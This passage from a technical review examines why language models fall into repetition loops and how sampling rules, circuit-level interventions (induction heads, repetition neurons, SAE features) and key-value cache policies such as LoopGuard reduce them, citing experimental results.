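Sequence rules act only when the next token would extend a copied passage. N-gram blocking forbids any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. In the example, the loop token's probability becomes 0 and the alternative's becomes 1. The rule also blocks copies that are correct. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that n-gram blocking lowered Llama-3-70B's scores by more than ten percentage points on both GSM8K and a test of general knowledge.

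That paper proposes a graded rule called DRY, after the initials of its title. For each candidate token, DRY finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, immediately followed by that candidate. If this run has M tokens and M ≥ a, DRY subtracts λ·b^(M−a) from the candidate's logit. The usual settings are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, which give a penalty of 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.45 for four and 7.5 for six. In the example, these penalties lower the loop token's probability to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.05 respectively.

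In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 12.4% of tokens extended a match of at least four tokens without any sampling rule. DRY reduced this to 6.5%, the repetition penalty to 8.3%, the frequency penalty to 9.7% and the presence penalty to 11.2%. A control that disturbed the distribution as often as DRY, but without looking for matches, reduced it only to 12.1%, so DRY's benefit comes from detecting copied sequences.

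To protect formatting, DRY stops its search for a match at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang show that this weakens the penalty on loops with frequent breaks. If a loop never has more than six tokens between breaks, the match cannot exceed five tokens and the penalty cannot exceed 4.3. In their generated text, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between breaks, as JSON records and short lines of dialogue often do.

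Their remedy is to count copies as well. The count term ignores the breaks and counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens came before the candidate. If that count, c, is at least two, the term subtracts 0.8·3^(c−2). In the example, this lowers the loop token to 0.90 with three matches and to 0.07 with four. The next table compares rules on 360 structured-output requests per model, with Qwen3-4B first and Llama-3.1-8B second in each cell. The JSON figures are based on only 45 outputs each, so small differences there mean little.

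| Rule added to the default settings | Loops that ran to the length limit | Share of requested items produced | Valid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 54 | 34% / 66% | 27% / 13% |
| Frequency penalty 0.1, whole output | 6 / 7 | 40% / 43% | 16% / 4% |
| Repetition penalty 1.1, whole output | 22 / 4 | 53% / 63% | 51% / 36% |
| DRY | 31 / 32 | 41% / 72% | 31% / 27% |
| DRY without breaks | 0 / 0 | 43% / 61% | 18% / 11% |
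| DRY with count term | 0 / 0 | 38% / 73% | 31% / 22% |
| Count term alone | 0 / 0 | 36% / 67% | 44% / 27% |

No sampling rule was best on every measure. A mild repetition penalty worked surprisingly well, though some loops continued. The frequency penalty stopped most of the long loops, but Llama produced far fewer of the requested items with it.

Studies have reached conflicting results on whether DRY harms reasoning. *Don't Repeat Yourself* found no loss on GSM8K with Llama-3-70B. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy on the harder MATH-500 by 14.2 and 11.4 points. Calculations often repeat expressions exactly, and DRY penalises this repetition. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Model size may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.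 Chen and Wang also let DRY search further back for repeats, but Qwen still lost 9.2 points on MATH-500 with the shorter range. The count term alone caused no clear loss on either benchmark.

Both rules interfere with copying that a user has requested. On 160 such requests per model, Qwen succeeded 126 times and Llama 120 times with the default settings. DRY reduced the successes to 29 and 17, and the count term alone reduced them to 76 and 62. When a task required the same long note in every record, the outputs under DRY contained extra spaces that broke the match, so they all scored zero.

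*LZ Penalty* (2025) replaces the match-length formula with one from data compression. It adjusts each candidate token's logit according to how many extra bits a compressor would need if that token came next. A token that continues an earlier passage needs few extra bits, so it becomes less likely relative to tokens that introduce new text.

### Surprise targets and backtracking

*Mirostat* (2020) adjusts truncation to keep the text's unpredictability near a chosen target. It measures this by each token's surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the token's probability. The second version of the algorithm discards tokens whose surprise exceeds a cap and draws one of the rest. If the drawn token's surprise is below the target, the cap rises by a fraction of the difference, and if it is above, the cap falls by the same fraction. A run of predictable tokens therefore raises the cap and allows less likely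 ones.

With a target of 3 bits, the cap starts at 6. In the example, the loop token has a surprise of about 0.01 bits and the alternative 6.6, so Mirostat at first removes the alternative. If the adjustment fraction is 0.1, each loop token raises the cap by about 0.3 bits, and the alternative returns after three tokens. Mirostat then allows the model to leave the loop, but the alternative still has only a 1% chance at each step. Adjusting the cap by the average surprise of the whole text worked worse and left more repetition, probably because the average changes slowly when varied text turns into a loop.

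*XTC* (2026) removes likely tokens instead of unlikely ones. When several tokens exceed a probability threshold, such as 0.1, it removes all of them except the least likely. In Gemma 3 27B, this reduced the rate of repeated three-word sequences from 0.446 to 0.288. It would do nothing in the example, where only the loop token exceeds the threshold, so it can help only before a loop is established.

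All these rules choose one token at a time and never take it back, but the sampler in *Antislop* (2025) can backtrack. When the output matches a word, phrase or pattern on a list, the sampler returns to the first token of the match, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is set between 0 and 1, and draws again. In the example, the loop token's probability after rescaling falls to 0.91 at s = 0.1 and to about 0.001 at s = 0.5. If the sampler draws the same token again, it allows the pattern, which keeps it from correcting the same match endlessly. The method was built for overused phrases, but a repetition detector could trigger the same return.

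### Repetition in new words

None of these rules compares meanings. In a semantic loop, where the model repeats a point in different words, token penalties have few repeated tokens to penalize and sequence rules have no repeated sequence to block. Higher temperature or Mirostat may change the wording while the model continues to make the same point.

Suppressing exact copies can even shift some repetition into near-duplicate lines. When Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B outputs with no verbatim loop but mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. The combined share of outputs with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%. In the forced fiction of Roush and colleagues, DRY cut the share of texts with loops at a temperature of 1 from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but changed the quality score by at most 0.2 points out of 10.

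### When to intervene

The self-reinforcement effect is a reason to intervene early, while the probability of another copy is still moderate. *FOCUS & RePAIR* generated 1,000 texts and replaced two tokens at the onset of each loop, which cut the repetition rate from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling. However, it located each onset in a finished text. During generation, a system has to predict the loop or act on weak evidence, and the probes that De Negri and colleagues trained for this purpose often fired too late.

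DRY can penalise a third token after only two have matched, which is early enough to prevent many loops but also disrupts calculations that repeat expressions legitimately. The count term applies only when a 24-token match has already occurred twice with the same continuation, and it then grows quickly enough to overcome a strong loop. When it was used alone on five models, loops began in 92 of 1,800 structured outputs, but only one ran to the length limit. The term would still have wrongly penalised at least one token in 38% of Qwen3-4B's loop-free structured outputs, compared with 5% of its loop-free prose.

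A system that can backtrack has less need to predict loops. It can wait until a detector finds several copies of the same text, return to where the repetition began and the loop is still weak, and change a token there. This wastes the computing time spent on the discarded text. It also requires a delay before display, because the software cannot withdraw words that a user has already read.

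## Copying circuits and the effect of switching them off

Self-reinforcement requires some part of the network to find earlier copies of a phrase and promote whatever came next. The best-understood part that does this is a kind of attention head called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives a two-part test for one. In a sequence A B … A, where A and B are tokens, the head must attend to the earlier B while the model reads the second A, and it must raise the logit of B as the next token.

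### How an induction head works

The sequence A B C A B continues with C if the pattern holds. The induction head has to attend to the earlier C, but that token alone doesn't show that a B came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, describes how two kinds of head in successive layers solve this problem in a small model.

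In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and adds a record of the token there to the current position's activations. The third position now carries information about both its own token, C, and the token before it, B.

In the second layer, the induction head's query vector at the fifth position, where the current token is B, points in the direction that encodes "preceded by B". The key vector at the third position has a large component in the same direction, so the product q·k is large and softmax gives the third position most of the weight. The value vector from that position encodes C, and the head adds it to the activations at the fifth position in a form that raises C's logit.

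If the software picks C, C becomes the current token. The token after the earlier C was A, so the head now promotes A, then B, then C again. The circuit copies one token at a time, and each copied token sets up the next match, which is enough to sustain a loop. The tokens need not have occurred together in training, which would explain why Xu and colleagues found the self-reinforcement effect even in strings of random tokens.

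Large models contain such heads too. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Tom Lieberum gave several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models a long passage from Harry Potter in which the first paragraph appeared twice. In one head of GPT2-XL and one of GPT-Neo-2.7B, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. But the two-head account is complete only for small models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with feed-forward networks, which process each position separately.

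### Why more copies strengthen the match

A second copy of a phrase gives the induction head another position to match, and both positions hold the same next token. Suppose the context contains 100 tokens of other text and m copies of a ten-token sentence. One position in each copy matches the head's query with a score of 4, and every other position has a score of 0. The matching positions then receive a combined weight of

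m·e⁴/(m·e⁴ + 100 + 9m).

One copy gives a weight of 33%, two give 48%, five give 65% and ten give 74%. As copies accumulate, the weight approaches 86% rather than 100%, because each new copy also adds nine positions that do not match. The curves that Xu and colleagues measured rise and level off in a similar way.

Real induction heads vary more than this calculation assumes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head attended mainly to the latest copy of a Shakespeare phrase repeated seven times, while another attended about equally to all the copies. Older copies therefore have little effect on a head of the first kind.

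Induction heads also respond to more than a single matching token. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined how Llama-2-7B processes pairs of sentences that list alternatives, such as countries, with one item repeated. The model's induction heads were most active when the second pair of alternatives had the same wording in both sentences. In a verbatim loop, all the recent wording matches an earlier passage, which is the condition in which these heads respond most strongly.

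### The same circuit and learning from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. For example, a prompt might label "apple" as "fruit" and "carrot" as "vegetable", then leave "pear" for the model to label. A head that matched only identical tokens would find no earlier "pear", but one that matched similar words could attend to the label after "apple" and copy "fruit". The same match-and-copy operation continues a loop, except that here similar words also count as matches.

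Two kinds of evidence connect induction heads with in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. Removing them from a small attention-only model also impairs in-context learning. To remove a component, which is called ablation, researchers usually set its output to zero and then measure what the model can no longer do.

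The connection may not hold for every kind of in-context learning. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with less incentive to copy from the context. These models were 66% worse at verbatim repetition than an ordinary model, but they did better on 13 of 21 tasks that require more than copying. A model can therefore acquire some in-context learning without strong copying. Removing copying heads from a finished model could still harm it, because it may have come to depend on them.

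### Repetition neurons

Loops may also depend on the feed-forward network in each layer. Each neuron in this network computes a single number from the activations at one position, then adds its own fixed direction to them, scaled by that number. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active once text starts repeating and that promote further repetition.

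They studied three English models, Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and a Japanese one, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts generated by each model, with the first ten tokens sampled at random. A text qualified if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. It also needed at least 50 tokens on either side of the onset, meaning the start of the second copy.

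For every neuron n, they averaged its activity over the 30 tokens before the onset and the 30 tokens after it, across all the texts, and took the difference:

Δₙ = (average after onset) − (average before onset).

The neurons with the largest differences became the candidates. Only a few of the 170,000 to 330,000 neurons in each model had a very high Δₙ, and the activity of the top four in Gemma-2B kept growing as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer contained the most candidates, and a smaller group was in the intermediate layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the intermediate neurons detect the repetition and those in the last layer drive the copying.

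A high Δₙ shows only that a neuron is active during loops, so they also tested the effect of switching neurons off. In 100 new looping texts per model, they set the chosen neurons to zero from the onset of the loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings for selecting neurons, and worked better than switching off randomly chosen neurons. One Gemma-2B text listed parts of a home and then repeated "The driveway?" endlessly. With 600 neurons switched off, the model finished the list and wrote ordinary sentences about living in an old house.

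Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. In 100 texts without loops, Hiraoka and Inui added 1 to each chosen neuron's activity from the 51st token onward, and many of the texts began to repeat. In a passage about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention. The neurons seem to promote copying from the context in general, not just of words that are easy to repeat. Activating random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network.

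Switching the neurons off raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text only moderately in the English models. Perplexity rose much more in the Japanese model, but the test text was English, so this result is hard to interpret. Hiraoka and Inui did not test in-context learning.

Most of the looping texts still looped with the neurons off. Other components may have taken over the copying, the selection may have missed important neurons, or the loops may have had different causes. Hiraoka and Inui compared the positions of the neurons with those of induction heads and found matching peaks in Gemma-2B but no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA. Even in Gemma-2B, the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 and the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18.

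### Natural and prompted repetition

Experiments on Pythia models in 2025 tested whether all loops have the same cause by comparing repeated text that arose in two ways. In the natural condition, the model continued an excerpt from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and fell into a loop on its own. In the prompted condition, the context already contained the repetition and the model had to continue it. The repeated text was the same in both conditions, so any internal difference had to come from how the model arrived at it.

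Under greedy decoding, Pythia-1.4B looped after 82.5% of the prompts in the natural condition and all of those in the prompted condition. The repeated cycle was typically about 25 tokens long. Four measurements differed between the two conditions.

| Measurement in Pythia-1.4B | Natural repetition | Prompted repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and entropy | One token highly likely from the early cycles, so entropy is already low | Confidence low at first, then a marked rise around the second cycle |
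| Attention heads | Many heads across the network, active early | A few heads, with others increasingly pushing against repetition |
| Development during training | Appears early, without a defined circuit | Depends on heads that gradually specialise |
| Response to top-p, with several cycles in the context | Usually still loops, but often with different text | Usually continues the same text |

The prompted results fit the induction account well. A copying circuit has nothing to match until one cycle has occurred, so confidence should rise around the second. The account fits natural loops less well, because confidence was high before the copies had accumulated and no small group of heads stood out. Attention in these loops also fell disproportionately on tokens that carry little information. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to repetition when it cannot retrieve anything relevant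 from its context.

With top-p sampling, the model was given a prompt built around the title "Mortal Kombat: Legacy 720p HD Free Download" and kept repeating that title at p values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. After a natural prompt with a similar film title, it produced different text at 0.6 and did not loop at 1. Across the whole set, when the context held only a few cycles, low values of p left nearly every output repetitive in both conditions. However, the new cycles had little in common with those from greedy decoding, especially in the natural condition.

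These results are evidence against a single mechanism for all repetition, but they do not show two fully separate ones. Confidence reached similar levels in later cycles, and attention patterns also became more alike. A loop could therefore start through a diffuse process and then be driven by copying heads once there is enough repeated text to match. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The attention measurements are also correlational, because the experiments did not switch any heads off.

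The distinction affects how far other experiments generalise. The copies that Xu and colleagues made by hand and the artificial repeated sequences that researchers use to find induction heads both resemble the prompted condition, so an intervention aimed at those heads may work better on an established loop than on the process that started it.

### Induction heads that dominate the output

Attention heads add their outputs to the same activations, so several heads can promote different next tokens at once. A loop persists when the heads that promote it outweigh the rest of the network. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this dominance "toxicity" in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. In their account, induction heads contribute so much to the logits during repetition that other heads have almost no effect on the choice of token,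 and entropy collapses.

Suppose induction heads dominate the choice between two tokens, raising the loop token's logit by 6 relative to its competitor while the rest of the network favours the competitor by 2. The loop token then leads by 4 and has a probability of 0.98. If every step has this distribution, a ten-token cycle repeats in full 83% of the time. Halving the induction heads' contribution reduces the lead to 1 and the probability to 0.73, which lowers the chance of another complete cycle to 4%. The heads still favour the copied token, but the rest of the network can now change the outcome.

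Wang and colleagues propose scaling the heads down in this way instead of removing them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 2.21 to 2.25 with their preferred logarithmic scaling and to 2.31 when they halved the heads' output. These increases are small, but perplexity does not measure whether the model can still learn from examples. Wang and colleagues warn that strong scaling impairs this in-context learning and that the strength needs tuning for each model.

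The evidence for the method is weak. The paper gives the best value of its scaling parameter as 2 in some places and 10 in another, and Wang withdrew it in December 2025. The idea of dominance is still plausible, because the probability of a loop token approaches one and something in the network must push it that high. But even if induction heads contribute heavily in artificial copying tasks, that does not show that they cause most natural loops.

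### Suppressing repetition features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can have side effects. SAE features are usually more specific, so switching one off might have fewer. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for features that cause repetition in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

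They first found the layers that contribute most to repetition. For example, they gave a model the text "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer raised the logit of "Jack" above that of "Jackson". In each model, the largest contributions came from an intermediate layer and a late one. They then amplified every SAE feature in those layers, one at a time, while the model answered questions. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the answers reached a repeat score of at least 0.4.

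The repeat score is a weighted share of the words that occur more than once. With equal weights, one copy of the fox sentence scores 2/9 (0.22) because only "the" occurs twice, while two copies score 1. Ordinary answers therefore score above zero. The features that recurred were mostly related to names, times and mathematics, with names the most common.

Amplifying every repetition feature in one late layer raised Llama-3.1-8B's repetition score from 0.25 to 0.66 on questions that ask for lists. Amplifying the same number of other features raised it only to 0.27. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because Yao and colleagues chose the features for their ability to raise this score on the same three sets of questions. Suppressing the features better tests whether they contribute to repetition that occurs without intervention.

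Suppression in that layer lowered the score on list questions from 0.25 to 0.18. On ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove, the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. In a separate comparison of methods, suppression had a larger effect, lowering scores on list questions from 0.28 under greedy decoding to 0.13 in Gemma, from 0.26 to 0.13 in Llama and from 0.36 to 0.13 in GPT2-small. Top-k sampling, which doesn't require access to the network's activations, lowered the score to 0.14 in Gemma and 0.13 in GPT2-small, but only to 0.19 in Llama.

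Yao and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that the method does not harm the model's performance. Perplexity was higher than with greedy decoding in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. It rose from 8.70 to 23.14 for GPT2-small on list questions and fell in all three Llama tests. Loops have very low perplexity, so removing them should raise it without necessarily making the text worse, and a fall in perplexity does not show that the answers are correct. The main experiments do not test in-context learning, the ability most likely to suffer.

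Strongly amplifying a feature for names can make a model write names over and over, just as steering toward a topic can fill its answers with that topic. This repetition does not show that the feature is part of a general mechanism for loops. Suppressing the feature might also reduce legitimate uses of names, such as in a list of people.

### Reducing repetition without losing in-context learning

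Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured both sides of the trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B. They selected repetition neurons with Hiraoka and Inui's method. To find induction heads, they repeated random sequences of 50 tokens four times and chose the heads with the strongest attention to the matching positions. The top 3% was 31 of the model's 1,024 heads.

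They tested in-context learning with five classification tasks. In one, the prompt showed letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they repeated, such as X K X K, or "Bar" if they had no pattern, such as I Y P X, and the model had to label a new sequence. Other tasks used different letter patterns or pairs of words from fixed categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The main measure was recall, the share of patterned inputs that the model labelled correctly. To measure looping, Doan and colleagues took 100 texts that had looped under greedy decoding and switched off the components at the onset of the loop. The table gives changes in recall with ten examples in the prompt.

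| Components switched off | Effect on looping texts | Change in recall on patterned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in middle layers | Fewer loops | −2 to −7 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in late layers | Up to 40% fewer loops | −38 to −68 points |
| Top 3% of induction heads | Sharp drop in loops | −53 to −77 points |
| Late neurons and induction heads together | Not reported | More than −90 points in three of five tasks |

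The joint result suggests that the heads and neurons have partly different functions. If they formed a single chain in which every link was essential, removing the second group after the first would do no further damage. Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, but they did not trace signals from the heads to the neurons. The joint result fits this sequence only if some of the signal can bypass each group.

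The drop in recall on patterned inputs also somewhat overstates the loss of ability. With the induction heads off, the model improved by 3 to 38 points at labelling inputs without a pattern, perhaps partly because it shifted toward answering "Bar" whatever the input. In the letter-repetition task, recall fell by 77 points on patterned inputs and rose by 15 on the others. The two classes were equally large, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. This is still a severe loss, and Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs.

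Switching off middle-layer neurons gave the best compromise. It changed BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by less than one point when Llama translated Czech, German and Chinese into English. Switching off late-layer neurons lowered BLEU by 4 to 12 points. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with five examples in the prompt, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) went from 0.889 to 0.896 with the middle neurons off and to 0.857 with the late ones off.

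The translation tests do not confirm that the middle-layer intervention reduces repetition in practical tasks. Less repetition should have raised the share of distinct word pairs in the translations, but it fell by 0.003 to 0.005. Translations seldom loop, so the intervention had little to improve. The evidence that it reduces repetition comes from the 100 looping texts, and results on other tasks suggest that it does little harm.

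Another difficulty with targeting induction heads is that removing randomly chosen heads also reduced looping to some extent, while removing more than the top 3% of induction heads brought part of the repetition back. In GPT-2 small and medium, ablating induction heads even increased local repetition. These findings fit the view that many heads contribute to natural loops and that removing some can leave the model with less useful context, which may itself lead to repetition.

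The method of ablation also affects the result. Zero may be an unusual value for a component, so setting it to zero can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to its normal function. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average output. In one test of which attention head drove a particular SAE feature, the answer depended on whether zero or the average was used. Scaling a component down gradually, as Wang and colleagues tried with heads, would avoid some of this disruption, and Doan and colleagues suggest testing this on neurons.

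The timing of an intervention may matter as much as its target. In the looping tests, the components worked normally until the loop began, whereas in the classification tests they were off throughout. A system with a loop detector could suppress the copying circuit only when a loop begins, so in-context learning would be impaired for just a short stretch. However, the repeated text would still be in the context when the system switched the components back on, and they could resume copying it unless the system had also removed the copies.

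## Attention that locks onto repeated text

A language model can use earlier text only through attention. Softmax makes each attention head's weights add up to one, so when a repeated passage gains weight, the rest of the context loses it. Suppose one position out of a hundred has a score of 6 and the others have a score of 0. That position gets 80% of the weight. If another position's score then rises to 8, that position gets 86% and the first one drops to 12%.

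### Attention sinks and the key-value cache

An attention head must distribute all its attention weight across the context, even when nothing there matches its query. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that models put much of this spare weight on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens are. Early tokens suit this role because every later position can attend to them.

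The attention weight on a sink has little effect on the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has an unusually small value vector, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the activations. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that attending to this token is useful because it keeps a model from mixing information from too many tokens.

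Xiao and colleagues discovered sinks while studying the key-value cache, which stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that the software does not have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with every token. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model whose cache takes up 4.1 GB after 32,000 tokens, on top of 15.5 GB for the weights. Many systems therefore limit the cache and evict, or delete, some of its entries. An evicted token stays in the text, but the model can no longer attend to it.

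The simplest cache policy keeps only the latest tokens. With the last 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, the perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning. StreamingLLM, the cache policy they built on this finding, always keeps a few initial tokens and the most recent ones.

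### How repeated words come to resemble the first token

Some models, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually stop and write something unrelated. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the circuit that creates attention sinks.

In LLaMA-2-7B, the circuit begins in the first attention layer. Heads there give more weight to other tokens than to the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it distinctive activations. A few "sink neurons" in the next layer respond by adding very large values to these activations, which raises their norm, or overall length. Later heads attend strongly to the first token as a result.

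A long run of a single token has a similar effect. All n copies start with the same value vector v, so any weighted average of them is also v, which is what a head would output if the token stood alone. Only the k tokens before the run can change the result. Each of them gets a weight of at most e^δ/n, where δ depends on how far the scores can differ. If no value vector is longer than r, the head's output differs from v by at most

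2rk·e^δ/n.

This limit shrinks toward zero as n grows. Yona and colleagues extend the proof through all the layers to show that the last copy in a long enough run becomes indistinguishable from the same token at the start of a text. In practice, a false sink appeared after about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1-7B, 1,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. Some tokens, such as "dust", did not become sinks in LLaMA-2.

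Yona and colleagues tested the role of the sink neurons by setting the neurons' output to zero while the model read tokens repeated 1,200 times. The norms of both the first token and the repeated tokens fell sharply, which shows that the same neurons cause the extreme values in both cases. They measured only norms in this test, not what the model wrote next. To test the effect on output, they used a patch that holds a sink neuron at its ordinary value everywhere after the first token. They report that the patch prevents the divergence, but they give sample outputs rather than a success rate. The patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between −1.8 and +1.0 points.

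Repetition can therefore stop on its own, even though each early copy makes the next more likely. This may be because repeated tokens acquire the small value vectors of an attention sink along with its large norm, so heads that attend to them copy very little.

A model that stops one repetition can still produce faulty text. One LLaMA-1 output went from repeating the word "poem" to repeating sentences about industrialisation in the United States. After 50 repeats of "as", Pythia-12B wrote a close paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing from its training data. Filtering out repeated words would not remove the weakness, because Yona and colleagues also created false sinks with pairs of different tokens that the same first-layer head handles.

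The proof applies to a single repeated token, whose copies all have the same value vector. The tokens of a repeated sentence have different value vectors, so their average need not match any of them. This may be why the fox sentence could continue for 1,490 copies.

Position encoding also affects how attention responds to repetition. Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In three LLaMA and Mistral models, the share was 92% to 99% on normal text but fell to zero when the whole input was one repeated token. Every copy had the same activations in these models, so none stood out as the sink. In GPT2-XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

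Newer models may not have this weakness in the same form. Some have gates that can reduce a head's output to almost nothing, which removes the need for a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the most effective kind of gate reduced first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a gate eliminates sinks only if it responds to the current activations. Training also matters. In the small, briefly trained models tested in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gates had not learned to close, and their effect on sinks was too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

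### Why the attention pattern repeats with the text

When a model repeats whole phrases, its attention can also concentrate on the recent copies. Dongjie Xu and colleagues, who developed LoopGuard, examined selected attention heads in four layers during such loops. These heads put most of their weight on narrow stretches of the repeated text, and the pattern persisted from step to step.

Their explanation depends on rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order. The model splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let R(θ) be a rotation by the angle θ, and let ω be the rotation per position, which differs from pair to pair. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score between a query at position t and a key at position i is

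s(t, i) = Σ q(t) · R(ω(i − t)) k(i),

where the sum runs over the pairs. The positions appear in the rotation only through their difference, i − t. Now suppose the text repeats every P tokens and the queries and keys nearly do so too, so that q(t) ≈ q(t − P) and k(i) ≈ k(i − P). Moving both positions back by P gives

s(t − P, i − P) = Σ q(t − P) · R(ω((i − P) − (t − P))) k(i − P)

= Σ q(t − P) · R(ω(i − t)) k(i − P)

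≈ s(t, i).

In a nine-token cycle, for example, the score between tokens 100 and 91 is almost the same as that between tokens 91 and 82. If the queries change by at most a from one cycle to the next and the keys by at most b, each pair adds at most ‖k‖a + ‖q‖b + ab to the error, where ‖k‖ and ‖q‖ are the lengths of the earlier key and query pairs. A head that attended to a useful earlier token in one cycle will therefore tend to attend to the corresponding token in the next.

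The derivation assumes that the text is already repeating, so it can explain why a loop lasts but not why it begins. Equal scores also do not guarantee equal weights, because each cycle adds new positions to the softmax. Dongjie Xu and colleagues argue that small departures from the loop die out, but this holds only if the model's update shrinks them, which they assume but do not measure.

### Cache policies that preserve repetition

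Many cache policies use past attention to select which tokens to keep. H2O adds up the attention each token has received during the run, and SnapKV averages the attention from a window of recent queries. If heads concentrate on repeated text, both policies rank it highly. They may then keep the copies and evict other context, which leaves the model with less to attend to outside the loop.

Cai and colleagues saw this happen when a reasoning model worked out 10% of a class of 30 students. The model went back over its answer 13 times, and SnapKV filled much of its limited cache with these restatements. Their own policy, R-KV, gives each token the score

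Z = λI − (1 − λ)S,

where I is its importance according to attention and S measures how similar its key is to the other keys. With λ = 0.1, similarity counts heavily against a token. Under ordinary sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model matched its full-cache accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with a cache only 10% as long as its average output. On the MATH-500 problems it needed 34%. These tests measured accuracy, not how often the model looped.

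Other comparisons disagree about whether SnapKV or R-KV is better. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) found that H2O and a version of SnapKV adapted for long outputs were the best policies for reasoning models. With 128 to 512 cache entries, one such model solved 72% to 74% of grade-school maths problems under SnapKV but 4% to 17% under R-KV. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking with larger caches. Across five mathematics and science tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 54.7% with R-KV and 49.2% with SnapKV. Generation settings may also have contributed to the difference, since Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding and stopped outputs at 2,048 tokens, while Chang and colleagues used sampling.

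Ranking by attention is therefore not always harmful, but it may be unnecessary. *Random Attention* (2026) reports that keeping the prompt and evicting at random from the rest matched the strongest policies across four models and six tasks.

### Removing the repeated text from the cache

LoopGuard tries to stop a loop by deleting the copies from the cache. It monitors three signals:

- The type-token ratio of the last 256 tokens is below 0.2.
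- Their compression ratio is below 0.12.
- The most likely next token has had a probability above 0.9 for about six steps in a row.

At least two of the three signals must be present. A 256-token window shows the first only if it contains at most 51 distinct tokens, so a cycle with more distinct tokens than that must show both of the others.

Tables and lists can also briefly set off two signals, so LoopGuard checks that the repetition persists. Either the recent text must have added almost nothing new for four steps in a row, or the end of the text must match a stretch a short distance back. LoopGuard never acts during the first 64 tokens or within 32 tokens of its last intervention.

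When LoopGuard acts, it removes the repeated blocks from the cache and keeps at most 1,024 entries: the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older context, and some recent tokens from outside the repeated blocks. If the loop soon returns, LoopGuard keeps fewer recent tokens the next time. The repeated text stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it directly.

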